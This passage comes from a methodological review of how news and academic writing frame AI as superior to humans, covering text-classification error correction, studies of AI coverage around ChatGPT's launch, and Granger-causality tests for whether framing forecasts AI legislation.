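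LOME works one sentence at a time, and Ryazanov and colleagues analysed only sentences that named AI or ChatGPT. If an article introduces an AI system and continues, "It now outperforms most radiologists", their analysis omits the second sentence. LOME's errors can also look like findings. Only a few roles of AI changed significantly in frequency after the launch of ChatGPT, and in many cases of one such role, LOME had mistaken AI computer programs for research programmes. The researchers discovered this only because they went back and read the sentences.

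### Trained classifiers and language models

A supervised classifier learns from articles that people have already coded. A large language model can be given the codebook in its prompt and label articles without further training. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, compared both methods with human coding, using US news about the 2022 mpox epidemic rather than AI. Two of the researchers defined seven frames, including public health failure and racial disparities, and coded 100 articles twice, discussing their disagreements in between. The researchers then tested the models against one coder's final labels.

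They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance agreement matters for rare frames. If 90 percent of articles lack a frame, a program that labels every article "absent" will be right 90 percent of the time, but its kappa will be zero.

| Coder | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
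| Two people, first round | 86% | 0.57 |
| Two people, second round | 95% | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, instructions only | 87% | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, instructions only | 80% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with training | 82% | 0.48 |
| DeBERTa, with training | 86% | 0.45 |
| BERT, with training | 85% | 0.41 |
| Naïve Bayes, with training | 83% | 0.28 |

Naïve Bayes considers which words an article contains and ignores their order. It matched the standard 83 percent of the time, but its kappa was low. BERT and DeBERTa, smaller language models that take account of context, did better after training on up to 400 coded articles.

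Scores for individual frames varied widely around these averages. Claude scored 0.95 on articles about racial disparities and the name "monkeypox", but only 0.42 on epidemic preparedness, where DeBERTa scored 0.52. Even Naïve Bayes beat Claude on the most common frame, which concerned sexual stigma and had a fairly distinctive vocabulary. Results for the rarer frames are unreliable because each appeared in only about ten of the 100 test articles.

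The language models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models would probably score higher. Better models probably won't eliminate all the error, because some of what researchers attribute to a model may come from a definition that careful readers understand differently. Even two people who had written the codebook together agreed only at 0.57 before they discussed their disagreements.

Researchers who use language models also make many small choices, such as which model to use and how to word the instructions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. With the best models, about 31 percent of the conclusions were wrong. For some model set-ups, over 65 percent were wrong when the task was to classify ideology or frames. Picking a convenient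 model and wording could also produce a statistically significant result for 94 percent of the hypotheses where no effect existed. Someone who wants framing to predict AI laws could easily do the same without noticing. To guard against this, researchers can fix the model, its version and the instructions before looking at the dates of any laws.

The same study offers some support for coding by hand. With 100 human labels alone, false positives fell to around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when Baumann and colleagues mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. But a sample of 100 is too small to detect most real changes in a frame that appears in one article in twenty.

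People who check a model's work should not see its answers first. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues had ten people classify ten texts on migration and then read a language model's reasons for its choices. The participants rated the reasoning 4.1 out of 5 on average, and often found it sensible even where the model had chosen a different frame from theirs. Seeing a model's reasons may help a coder who is stuck, but in a validation exercise it would push the human labels towards those of the model they are supposed to test.

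### A superiority index

Once each article has a label, a researcher can combine the two opposing frames into one number:

S = (M − H) / (M + H)

Here M is the number of articles in a month with the machine-superiority frame, and H is the number with the human-superiority frame. The index runs from −1, when all these articles have only the human-superiority frame, to +1, when all have only the machine-superiority frame. An article with both frames counts once in each total and moves the index towards zero. The index is an illustration, not an established measure from published research, although Wlezien and Soroka similarly subtracted mentions of spending cuts from mentions of increases.

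Suppose that 1,000 articles mention AI in March, and 60 use the machine-superiority frame and 40 the human-superiority frame. The index is (60 − 40) / 100 = 0.2. In April the counts are 90 and 30, so the index rises to 0.5.

The index does not show how many articles it is based on. Counts of 3 and 1 give 0.5, as do counts of 300 and 100. If the articles were independent, the standard error of the index would be about 0.43 with four articles and 0.04 with 400. The index also leaves out articles that make no comparison, so it can reach 0.5 in a month when few articles compare AI with people. It is therefore best to publish it alongside M and H, each as a share of all AI coverage. These shares also show whether the index rose because the machine-superiority frame became more common or because the human-superiority frame became less common, which might have different political consequences.

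CSET's counts suggest how short the periods can be. Its 3,207 framed articles over nine years average about 30 a month across all four frames, and about six a month for the "world without work" frame. A weekly series for that frame would mostly jump between zero, one and two. Averaging over several months smooths the series, but the average must use only past months. A three-month average centred on March includes April's articles, which a forecaster working at the end of March would not have had.

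### How can most of the flagged articles be wrong?

A classifier's sensitivity is the proportion of articles with the frame that it flags, and its specificity is the proportion of articles without the frame that it does not flag. If 5 percent of 10,000 articles carry the frame, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would flag 400 articles correctly and 475 incorrectly.

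| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame present | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Frame absent | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

The classifier labels 94 percent of the 10,000 articles correctly, but it flags 875 of them (8.75 percent) when only 500 (5 percent) should be flagged. Of the 875 flags, 475 (54 percent) are false. These outnumber the 400 correct flags because even a small error rate produces many mistakes across the 9,500 articles that should not be flagged.

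If researchers know the two error rates, they can work backwards. The flagged share (p) consists of correct flags and false ones, so with a true share of t:

p = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for labels from language models:

t = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

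In the example, this gives (0.0875 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.05, the true share. The correction can be large in practice. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, lowers its estimate of promotional posts from 23.9 to 15.0 percent.

Researchers have to estimate the error rates from articles that people have coded, and for rare frames the result depends heavily on specificity. If they estimate specificity at 0.93 instead of 0.95, the formula gives 2.4 percent, and at 0.97 it gives 7.5 percent. Even 400 hand-coded articles without the frame would leave a margin of about two percentage points either way in the specificity estimate. When the flagged share is smaller than the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets to zero. CSET's 2.6 percent would produce a negative number at any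 specificity below 97.4 percent. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which deals with events as rare as one in a thousand police crash reports, avoids the problem by first narrowing the search to reports where the event is common and correcting only within those. A researcher could do the same with AI news by first selecting articles that compare AI with people, but would then need a separate estimate of what that step missed.

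The human labels also add uncertainty. The corrected share of educational posts in *AraCrypto-ML* is 19.5 percent using the agreed labels, 12.7 percent using only the first coder's labels, and 24.0 percent using only the second's.

These errors also distort the superiority index. Suppose that machine superiority and human superiority each appear in 5 percent of 10,000 articles, so the true index is zero. One classifier detects machine superiority with the error rates above and flags 875 articles. Another detects human superiority with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.98, and flags 590. The measured index is 0.19, an apparent lead for machines that is entirely due to classifier errors.

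Researchers seldom correct for classification errors. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reviews 48 studies that used trained text classifiers. Most reported measures of accuracy, but only one corrected its results. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also point out that errors related to another variable in the analysis can make a relationship appear where none exists. The common belief that errors only make real relationships look weaker is true of random errors in the simplest regressions. Their example is a tool for detecting toxic comments, which was 92 percent accurate but too often labelled comments as toxic when the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity.

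Articles about a proposed AI law often mention jobs, danger and loss of control. A classifier might wrongly label some of them as using the machine superiority frame, which would then seem to spread whenever a legislature was considering a bill. The measured frequency of the frame would predict laws quite well, but only because it partly counted articles about them. Researchers can check for this by measuring the classifier's error rates separately for articles that mention legislation. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend also including the errors in the statistical model, using a hand-coded sample to estimate them.

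### Framing shifts that never happened

The share of AI articles that use a frame can change across a group of outlets even when no outlet changes how often it uses that frame. For example, a business website might use the machine-superiority frame in 2 percent of its AI articles and a tabloid in 10 percent. If the website publishes 800 AI articles in the first year and the tabloid publishes 200, the combined share is 3.6 percent. If their individual rates stay the same the next year but the website publishes 400 and the tabloid 600, the combined share rises to 6.8 percent.

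The mix of outlets changed in a similar way around the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. In Ryazanov and colleagues' data, which cover six months on either side, only about 1 percent of Fox News's articles on AI came from before the launch, while *Forbes* was already covering the subject heavily. Archives also change. Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for sources that entered or left their database, and some outlets appear in it only in 2020, though they report that their main conclusions do not depend on this. The usual remedy is to calculate the share for each outlet and average the results with fixed weights. In the imaginary example, equal weights give 6 percent in both years.

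Changes in vocabulary are harder to deal with. Some articles stop matching the search, such as the 209 that Ryazanov and colleagues found that mentioned ChatGPT but never used the term "AI". Other articles start matching the frame by accident. As AI companies multiply, reporters write more often that one company's model outperforms another's, and a dictionary that contains "outperforms" will flag these articles even though they don't mention humans. Suppose this lowers the specificity in the earlier example from 0.95 to 0.92. With the true share still at 5 percent, the flagged share rises from 8.75 to 11.6 percent. If the true share had instead doubled to 10 percent and the specificity had stayed at 0.95, the flagged share would have been 12.5 percent, so a change in how reporters use one word would look almost the same on a graph as a real doubling.

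The correction formula does not help if the researcher keeps using last year's error rates; in this case it would return 8.8 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) similarly warns that, for social media posts, error rates from a convenient test set will produce the wrong correction if the labelling model makes more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others.

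So the classifier needs a fresh random sample of hand-coded articles from each period, drawn from both the flagged and the unflagged ones, and the coders should, if possible, work without knowing the dates. This is expensive and, for a forecaster, slow. A program can label last month's news overnight, but two people may need weeks to read several hundred articles, settle their disagreements, and establish whether the jump on the graph is real.

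## Have news and research come to describe AI as superior to humans?

Between 2015 and 2018, stories about AI outperforming or replacing doctors became more common in three large newspapers. This is fairly direct evidence that the machine-superiority frame became more common, but it covers one profession and ends in 2019. Much of the later research covers the months around OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It mostly measures how much journalists wrote about AI, how worried the articles sounded, and how often writers described AI in human terms. All of these can change while the share of articles that present machines as better than people stays the same.

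### AI and doctors, 1980–2019

Bunz and Braghieri (2022), in *The AI doctor will see you now*, searched *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Daily Telegraph* and *The Guardian* for articles on AI and medicine. They found 365 from January 1980 to October 2019, but fully coded only the 171 from 2015 onwards that remained after they removed duplicates. For each article, they asked whether the AI replaced the doctor, whether it outperformed the doctor, and whether the writer addressed it as a person.

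Bunz and Braghieri answered yes to "outperforming" for 49 articles (29 percent), to "replacing" for 47 (27 percent) and to "person" for 42 (25 percent). Of all the articles, 16 percent met all three conditions and 62 percent met none. They conclude that the articles tend to present AI as outperforming human experts, though about seven in ten did not.

Descriptions of AI as outperforming humans and as replacing them both peaked in 2018 and fell slightly in 2019, while descriptions of AI as a person kept rising and overtook both. The number of articles also grew, from about 22 in 2015 to about 57 in 2018 before duplicates were removed, so the 2018 peak is weaker evidence of a framing shift than it appears.

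The coding was also rather generous. As an example of an article about AI replacing or outperforming doctors, Bunz and Braghieri give a 2019 *Guardian* story headlined "AI equal with human experts in medical diagnosis, study finds", which reports equal performance. They also did not count articles that presented doctors as better than machines, so their data can't show whether claims of machine superiority were becoming more common relative to claims of human superiority.

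In *The Wall Street Journal*, 49 percent of the articles met at least one condition, compared with 31 percent in the *Telegraph* and 29 percent in *The Guardian*. Bunz and Braghieri suggest that business reporters write more about speculative technology, whereas articles about a system already in use tend to personify it less. If so, a forecaster who relies on the financial press will see the machine-superiority frame more often than most newspaper readers do.

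For the years before 2015, Bunz and Braghieri examined only 11 of the 169 articles. These are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the frame is old. In 1984, a lung specialist told *The Wall Street Journal* that he was more likely to make an error than Puff, a diagnostic program he had helped design. In the 1990s, the same newspaper ran the headline "Computer 'Brain' Outperforms Doctors in Diagnosing Heart Attack Patients". In a 2012 *Guardian* article, the computer chess expert David Levy asked whether readers would prefer a human doctor who was right 80 percent of the time or a computer doctor that was right 95 percent of the time.

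The sample also includes the view that humans are superior to AI. A *Guardian* article of 1 January 2000 said that AI could not cope with unpredictability and would still need people in fields such as medicine. Its headline said that robots were not going to boss readers, and added "Not yet". Journalists were using both frames decades ago, so any shift would be in the proportion between them.

### The "AI versus human" narrative

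Paganoni and Becerra looked beyond medicine and studied 836 English and 826 Spanish articles from 2019 to 2024. Their "AI versus human" narrative, which includes claims that either AI or humans are superior as well as warnings of extinction, was about equally prominent in both languages. Some articles with this narrative discussed what remains unique to humans, such as emotional depth, humour and the ability to lie.

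Paganoni and Becerra also describe a change over time. When journalists wrote about big data, they used metaphors from nature, such as a flood of data or data as the new oil, and the main worry was privacy. When they wrote about AI, they compared it to human intelligence and emotions, and the worries came to include machines that surpass people and perhaps destroy them. This is a plausible account of how comparisons with humans became more common, although the name "artificial intelligence" makes them hard to avoid. Because it compares the coverage of two technologies, it doesn't show that coverage of AI itself changed between 2019 and 2024.

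In health news, researchers saw a move in the other direction. Earlier articles on big data focused on the risks of automation, while later ones focused more on how AI could help medical staff. An article might praise a program that assists a nurse, but it would count towards the machine-superiority frame only if it also said that the program did something better than the nurse.

Neither pair of researchers coded human and machine superiority as opposites, so neither dataset can provide both parts of the superiority index (M and H).

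### Fear, optimism and disappointment before ChatGPT

In 2016, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published one of the longest studies of AI news, covering 30 years of *The New York Times*. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality*, they found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. Fear of losing control often goes with a belief that machines will surpass people, but people can also lose control of a program much less intelligent than they are, such as a trading program. A rise in this fear is therefore evidence of perceived risk, and only indirect evidence that the news describes AI as superior.

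Most of the early research found favourable coverage. *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, from the German internet research institute CAIS, describes the reporting of that period as broadly optimistic and focused on benefits. It cites a study by Fischer and Puschmann of over 16,000 German articles and blog posts from 2005 to 2020. Economic perspectives were gaining ground, partly because business people so often spoke in the coverage.

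By the early 2020s, some of this enthusiasm had worn off in the United States. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles with AI as a main subject in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. There were few until 2015, but the number rose from about 2016, peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023. For a closer analysis, they chose 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022. These articles predate ChatGPT, so the analysis cannot contradict findings about later coverage.

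In that year, benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. But *The Wall Street Journal*, by far the most favourable of the three newspapers, supplied almost half of the sample. Weighting the three newspapers equally changes the figures to about 42 and 40 percent. Most articles contained neither extravagant promises about AI nor complaints that it had fallen short of them, but the complaints were more common than the promises. One *New York Times* article treated Watson, IBM's AI system, as a lesson in the dangers of hype.

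These results are closer to the human-superiority frame than the word "disappointment" suggests. Of the 208 articles, 53 percent mentioned shortcomings of AI, and some welcomed slow progress because it preserved jobs. Only five mentioned fears of mass unemployment, and terms such as "superintelligence" hardly appeared except when they were being criticised. However, 57 percent described AI as fast, capable or working well, including some that also mentioned shortcomings. Vicsek and colleagues did not record whether writers were comparing AI with people or with earlier promises about AI, so a writer who called a chatbot clumsy may not have meant that a person would do better.

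Whether an article emphasized benefits or costs depended heavily on whom it quoted. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12 percent of articles that quoted nobody with such a stake. Costs dominated in 63 percent of articles that quoted politicians or government officials, although there were only 35 of these. Coverage could therefore become more negative because reporters started quoting different people, even if none of those people had changed their minds.

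### What changed after the launch of ChatGPT?

Ryazanov and colleagues compared 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months before the launch and the six months after it. They report in their abstract that media attention rose tenfold, but by their own counts the monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, slightly more than a sixfold increase. AI also became more central to the articles, with average mentions per article rising from 8.8 to 11.8.

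They then looked for semantic frames connected with danger, such as warnings and risky situations. The share of articles with at least one rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Part of this increase may be automatic, because an article with more sentences about AI has more chances to include one. But danger-related frames also rose as a share of all frames in those sentences, from 1.76 to 2.19 percent, and this measure adjusts for the number of sentences. Warnings alone became about three times as common.

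Two annotators also read 400 sentences that contained a danger frame, half of them from before the launch. The first judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the second in 31 and 67.5 percent. The remaining sentences were neutral or presented AI as a protection against another danger. Much of the increase came from specific problems, such as fraud and cheating in exams, and some from vague mentions of "AI risks". A student can cheat with a chatbot that writes worse essays than a good student does, so even this large increase is little evidence that AI is being described as superior to humans.

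Sanguinetti and Palomo's *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) covers the same twelve months but uses only headlines. They collected 1,682 from one national and one regional newspaper in each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. Of these, 273 appeared before the launch and 1,409 after it. Positive sentiment fell by 26 percent and negative sentiment rose by 59 percent, although most headlines were still positive.

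Their main measure was an "AI anxiety" index, which combined nine features of a headline. One was whether AI was the grammatical agent, as in "AI writes a novel". Another was whether the headline suggested that AI might, for instance, make people obsolete or escape their control. But the index also included readability and the use of pronouns, which have more to do with attracting clicks. A newspaper could raise its score by writing simpler headlines, without changing its view of AI.

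After the launch, the index rose 10.6 percent overall, but it fell 6.8 percent in the national newspapers and rose 61.4 percent in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newspapers with little experience of covering AI had more trouble producing balanced headlines when interest suddenly grew.

The 61.4 percent rise in the index for regional newspapers is probably too high, because the mix of newspapers changed. The index rose by between 16 and 59 percent at *Manchester Evening News*, *Münchner Merkur*, the *San Francisco Chronicle* and *La Voz de Galicia*. The fifth regional paper, *Ouest France*, published very few headlines about AI. *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the lowest anxiety score of all ten newspapers, ran 79 headlines before the launch. Judging by the growth rates that Sanguinetti and Palomo report, its share of regional headlines fell from roughly three-quarters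 before the launch to about a third afterwards, so its low scores lowered the regional average much less.

Neither study compares AI news with news on other subjects, either. If headlines in general became more negative in early 2023, some of the change would have nothing to do with AI.

### Did journalists start to write about AI as if it were human?

Anthropomorphism means describing something in human terms, as when a writer says that a chatbot "thinks" or "refuses." One might expect more of this language if journalists increasingly saw AI as a rival to people, but the results are mixed.

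Ryazanov and colleagues counted sentences in which AI had a role such as thinker or speaker. The number rose from 190 to 1,011 after ChatGPT's launch, but their share of sentences about AI fell from 3.2 to 2.3 percent. The researchers suggest that writers had begun to mention AI in a wider range of contexts. Some of the apparent decline may also have come from journalists replacing "AI" with a product's name, because the count includes only sentences in which the word "AI" itself fills the role. A sentence such as "ChatGPT told me" would not count, and a separate analysis in the study found that many of ChatGPT's most common roles involved communication.

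Milena Belošević, a linguist at Bielefeld University, analysed 41,358 German sentences about AI from newspapers, technology blogs and other web texts from 2019 to 2024. In *Narrative construction of "AI" through anthropomorphising language in German public discourse* (2026), she reports that after ChatGPT appeared, newspapers became the main place for language that likens AI to a person. The most common type presented AI as something that acts. Writers rarely used pronouns that suggested AI was a person, but they did so slightly more often over time, especially in the press.

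The largest of these studies suggests that stronger claims about machine minds were uncommon. Nguyen and Wischnewski collected 18,032 articles published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 English-language outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. A summary of *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* reports that 1,631 of these articles were mainly about language models. Writers presented the technology as an agent in 45.5 percent of those articles, but as something with a mind in only 8.8 percent. The second share varied between outlets, but not noticeably between regions. Only about 6 percent of the sentences with a language model as their subject denied that it acted in this way.

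Nguyen and Wischnewski also found that describing AI in human terms could serve opposite purposes. It might repeat a company's marketing, offer a quick explanation, or insult the machine, as when writers called chatbots "bullshitters". Because that insult compares a chatbot to a person, researchers who use anthropomorphism as a proxy for the machine-superiority frame would wrongly count it as describing AI as superior.

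### Was the more worried tone about AI?

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, tried to separate worry about AI from the usual negativity of the news. They compared 8,924 English-language articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East with 4,000 articles that their search returned but were not really about AI. The articles date from January 2022 to September 2024. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified the moral of each story and summarized it in a few keywords.

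North American stories were more likely than those from other regions to have a cautionary moral, with keywords such as risk, greed or exploitation. The gap was 15.1 percentage points, but it shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative the articles were. They conclude that much of the caution is associated with a general negativity in North American news.

The adjustment may go too far. A story about people losing their jobs to AI will sound negative because of what it reports about AI, so adjusting for negativity also removes some of the caution that the researchers want to explain. Their comparison with other news is more convincing. An estimated 33 percent of the North American AI articles were negative, compared with 41 percent of articles on other subjects from the same region.

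This result does not rule out a shift after ChatGPT, because Piper and Pearman compared regions rather than earlier and later years. It suggests that researchers could better look for one by tracking the difference in tone between AI news and other news, which would stay level if all of a newspaper's coverage became gloomier by the same amount.

Chile may have gone in the opposite direction from the United States. In *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*, Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues (2026) studied 1,466 articles with AI in the headline from six news sites. The sample began between 2000 and 2014, depending on the site, and ended in October 2024. Before 2023, the three largest topics were AI and human identity, the need for new legislation, and the displacement of workers. From 2023, they were uncertainty about generative AI, faster medical advances, and unquestioned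 progress. Bucchi and colleagues describe this as a move from concern to optimism.

Their results fit that description only in part. The largest topic after ChatGPT's release was uncertainty, which had more words of sadness and anger than the other two topics. They also ran a separate topic model for each period, so the categories differ between periods, and a topic can disappear because the model divided the articles differently. In an earlier study of four Chilean newspapers from 2008 to 2023, Valderrama and colleagues found no significant change in topics. Bucchi and colleagues think their own choice of outlets and focus on headlines explain the difference.

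The topic on displaced workers is nevertheless relevant to superiority, because it included stories about AI doing tedious work faster than people and others about it failing to recognise hate speech, a task that requires social judgement. After 2022 this topic was no longer among the three largest. If the model's categories are reliable, the direct comparison of workers and machines became less prominent in Chile just as AI received much more coverage.

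### Academic writing

Academics have compared machines with people for as long as AI has existed as a field. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, trace the habit to Alan Turing's "imitation game", in which a machine tries to pass for a human. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. To find them, they searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and removed duplicates and papers that treated the subject only briefly from the 233 results.

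Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with human abilities and measure its progress through contests such as chess, Go or difficult exams. Bareis and colleagues call this a staged competition between humans and machines, and they repeat the objection that winning a particular contest does not show general ability. In their view, many papers also assume, without giving enough evidence, that AI will come to equal or surpass people. One exception among the 81, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that the rapid growth in machine intelligence that others expect would run into physical limits and a lack of resources.

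These papers mostly deal with future superiority. One, by Leonard Dung, suggests that to take power, an AI system would have to be better than humans at things such as planning, persuasion and hacking. That claim differs from a news report that a program has beaten doctors at diagnosing heart attacks. A codebook that puts both under "machine superiority" would mix predictions with test results, and the two could easily become more common at different times.

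The review is also a poor guide to academic writing in general. Bareis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so they were bound to find authors who take powerful machines seriously, if only to argue against them. Other fields use different vocabulary. *Method, Mind, and Morality* describes a review of higher education journals by Bearman and colleagues, who found two main ways of writing about AI. One treated it as a change that universities had to make, and the other as something that shifted authority, including that of teachers.

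It is hard to tell whether academic writing changed before the news did, as the story about heart attacks shows. The story was based on a 1991 paper in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which reported that a neural network detected more heart attacks than physicians did. The paper cautiously called the program a possible "valuable aid", while *The Wall Street Journal* put "outperforms doctors" in a headline. A search for the machine-superiority frame might therefore find it in the newspaper and miss it in the research, even though the research necessarily came first. Bunz and Braghieri likewise note that people who study AI in use, in medicine or finance, tend to describe it as working together with humans.

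It remains unclear whether academic writing shifted before news coverage did. The review by Bareis and colleagues covers only one subject and was not designed to compare the timing of research and news. To settle the order, a researcher would have to apply one codebook to news articles and academic abstracts year by year, and date each paper from its first public release.

### Which shifts have a date?

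The table lists the changes that researchers have tied to a particular period. It leaves out the fear of losing control, which grew gradually in *The New York Times*, and the regional differences that Piper and Pearman found, which are not changes over time. The first row comes from CSET's keyword searches of US news.

| Period | Change | Source | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The "world without work" frame peaks as a share of US articles on AI | Imbrie and colleagues | Replacement of workers, so partly superiority |
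| 2018 | Stories about AI outperforming or replacing doctors peak in three newspapers | Bunz and Braghieri | Superiority, perhaps inflated by volume |
| 2016–2019 | AI articles in three US dailies increase, then decline after 2019 | Vicsek and colleagues | Volume |
| Six months after ChatGPT's launch | Articles on AI increase about sixfold on 18 news sites | Ryazanov and colleagues | Volume |
| Six months after ChatGPT's launch | Warnings triple as a share of frames, and AI becomes the usual source of danger | Ryazanov and colleagues | Risk |
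| Six months after ChatGPT's launch | Headlines in ten newspapers become less positive and more negative | Sanguinetti and Palomo | Tone |
| After ChatGPT's launch | German newspapers become the main place for human-like language about AI | Belošević | Anthropomorphism |
| 2023–2024 | Legislation and job losses drop out of the three largest topics in Chile | Bucchi and colleagues | Topics and tone, disputed |

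Both shifts that concern superiority peaked before ChatGPT's launch. The "world without work" frame declined after 2015, and there was a smaller decline in medical stories in 2019. A framing shift has to last, and neither decline suggests a lasting change. The changes after the launch are larger and appear in several corpora, but they concern volume, risk, tone and human-like language. None of the corpora extends beyond 2024, so they cannot show whether the machine-superiority frame has spread in the past two years.

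The ChatGPT shift is also hard to date precisely. Ryazanov and colleagues and Sanguinetti and Palomo divided their articles at 30 November 2022, so their averages would show a change "after ChatGPT" even if the wording had changed only months later. Coverage grew so quickly that the later articles dominate those averages. Of Sanguinetti and Palomo's 1,409 post-launch headlines, 446 came from May 2023 alone. By then, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and warned of machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The averages cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the letter's, and a researcher would need the weekly share of each frame to do so.

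## How can one test whether framing forecasts policy?

Suppose a researcher has reliable quarterly series for the share of AI articles that use the machine-superiority frame and the number of AI bills introduced. The usual test of whether framing helps predict bills is one that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969 and that Wlezien and Soroka applied to US spending. The test is a reasonable start, but a frame can pass it and still be useless for forecasting.

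### The Granger test

The test compares two predictions of the number of bills. One uses only the numbers of bills in earlier quarters, and the other also uses the frame's share in those quarters. Korfiatis (2026), in *grangersearch*, gives the equation for the fuller prediction, which in slightly simpler notation is:

Y(t) = a + b1 × Y(t−1) + … + bk × Y(t−k) + c1 × X(t−1) + … + ck × X(t−k) + e(t)

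Here Y(t) is the number of bills in quarter t, X(t) is the frame's share, a is a constant, and k is the number of past quarters, or lags. The b coefficients measure how strongly earlier numbers of bills predict the current number, and the c coefficients measure what earlier framing adds to that prediction. The error, e(t), is the part of Y(t) that the equation does not predict.

If every c is zero, framing adds nothing. To test this, the researcher fits the equation with and without the X terms, and each time squares the errors and adds them up. Extra terms never make the fit worse, so the question is whether they reduce the total by more than chance would:

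F = [(R − U) / k] / [U / (T − 2k − 1)]

R is the total squared error without framing, U is the total with framing, and T is the number of quarters. Suppose T is 40, the model uses two lags, and adding framing reduces the error from R = 100 to U = 80. F is then (20 / 2) / (80 / 35), or about 4.4. If framing added nothing, F would be at least this large only about 2 percent of the time, so the researcher would report that framing "Granger-causes" bills.

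Elvira (2026) points out in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* that the name "Granger causality" is misleading, because the test detects whether one series helps predict another, not whether it acts on it. Researchers usually run the test in both directions. In Korfiatis's example, using Canadian data from 1980 to 2000, employment predicted unemployment (p = 0.000003) but not the reverse (p = 0.30). If framing predicted bills and bills also predicted framing, the press and the legislature might be responding to each other.

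The result also depends on the number of lags. With one lag, the test could miss a frame that takes three quarters to affect bills. With eight, the researcher must estimate 17 coefficients from 40 quarters, and the same reduction from 100 to 80 gives an F of only 0.7, far from significant. Researchers often choose the number of lags with an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra lag. The two common criteria, Akaike's and the Bayesian, can lead to different choices because the Bayesian penalty is nearly twice as heavy with 40 quarters.

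Korfiatis advises checking whether a result holds across several plausible lags. This is safer than the automatic search in the same software, which tries each lag and reports the one with the smallest p-value. Someone who ran that search on a dozen frames would probably find one that seems to predict AI laws only by chance.

### Vector autoregression

A vector autoregression (VAR) adds a second equation that predicts framing, so each series depends on its own past and the other's. Researchers use the fitted equations to estimate how large an effect is and how long it lasts.

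An impulse response traces what follows a one-off surprise. Suppose that half of any change in either series carries over to the next quarter, that each extra percentage point in the frame's share adds 0.4 bills a quarter later, and that bills do not affect framing. If the share unexpectedly rises by one point, the VAR predicts 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 extra bills in the next four quarters, respectively. A response spread over a year like this is more useful to a forecaster than one that ends before anyone has coded the articles.

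A variance decomposition divides the uncertainty in a forecast by source. In the same example, suppose a typical surprise is one percentage point for framing and one bill for the number of bills, and the surprises are unrelated. Framing then accounts for none of the uncertainty about the number of bills next quarter, but about 24 percent of the uncertainty four quarters ahead.

Surprises in both series often arrive in the same quarter, and the equations cannot show which came first. The researcher has to choose, usually by ordering the series, and the standard calculation assigns the shared part of the surprises to whichever series is listed first. Putting the press first makes it look more influential, so it is worth trying both orders.

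Long time steps cause a related problem. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) gives the example of rain that reaches a small river within hours, an effect the test cannot detect in daily measurements. Speeches that follow the news within days would likewise appear simultaneous with it in quarterly data. This may partly explain why Wlezien and Soroka found a significant effect of coverage on spending only after they split the year in two.

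### Why do trending series give false positives?

The standard test assumes that both series are stationary, meaning that their average and variability do not change over time. This assumption fails if the machine-superiority frame spreads throughout a decade in which legislatures also introduce more and more AI bills. Sales of electric cars rose over the same years and might appear to predict AI bills just as well.

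If both series grow steadily for 40 quarters, those quarters provide closer to one piece of evidence than 40. The usual significance calculation treats them as if they contained much more independent information, so it finds relationships between unrelated series far too often. Including past values of the number of bills reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Researchers can check for drift with a unit-root test, such as the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, and then replace each value with its change since the previous quarter. If the two series drift but stay close to each other in the long run, an error correction model is more suitable because it keeps that long-run relationship. In the series of changes, a lasting shift in framing appears as a single spike in the quarter when it happened. The shift therefore counts as only one event in the test, which accurately reflects how little evidence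 the original series contained.

### Why is passing the test not the same as forecasting?

Researchers usually run the Granger test on the whole series, including the quarters they say framing predicts. They fit the coefficients to those quarters, and may also have chosen the frame, the newspapers and the lags after seeing the data. A significant result shows that framing would have helped someone forecast policy if they already knew the coefficients and these other choices.

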